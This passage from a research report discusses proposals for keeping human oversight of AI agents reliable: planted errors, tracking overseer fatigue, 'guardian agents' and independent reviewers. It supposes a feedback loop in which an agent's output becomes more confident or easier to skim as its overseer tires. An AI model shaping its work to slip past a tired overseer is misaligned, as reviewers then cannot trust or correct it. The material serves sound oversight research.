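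Planted errors could also help with the training loop. Mitchell and colleagues say developers should compare approvals with independent measures of how good the oversight was. A developer could give less weight to approvals from sessions where the overseer missed a planted error, and leave the approval of the error itself out of training.

### Proposals without a test

Two of the monitoring measures are new in Mitchell and colleagues' paper and have not been tested yet. One tracks whether overseers ask for more information as the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer gets tired, and could provide the first direct evidence of the feedback loop. Both would need a way to separate fatigue from growing experience, since a practised overseer may also ask fewer questions.

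The paper also mentions "guardian agents" that watch for signs of failing oversight and alert the person. No one appears to have tested these with overseers of AI agents either. They would add another AI, and people could wrongly take a lack of alerts from it to mean that they are paying enough attention.

Another proposal is to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval. The requester usually wants the job finished, so an independent reviewer would have less reason to approve the work without checking it carefully. But an outsider may have to ask what the requester meant. An experiment could compare how well requesters, independent reviewers and pairs of the two catch errors that depend on the user's intent, and then question each of them about what the agent had done.
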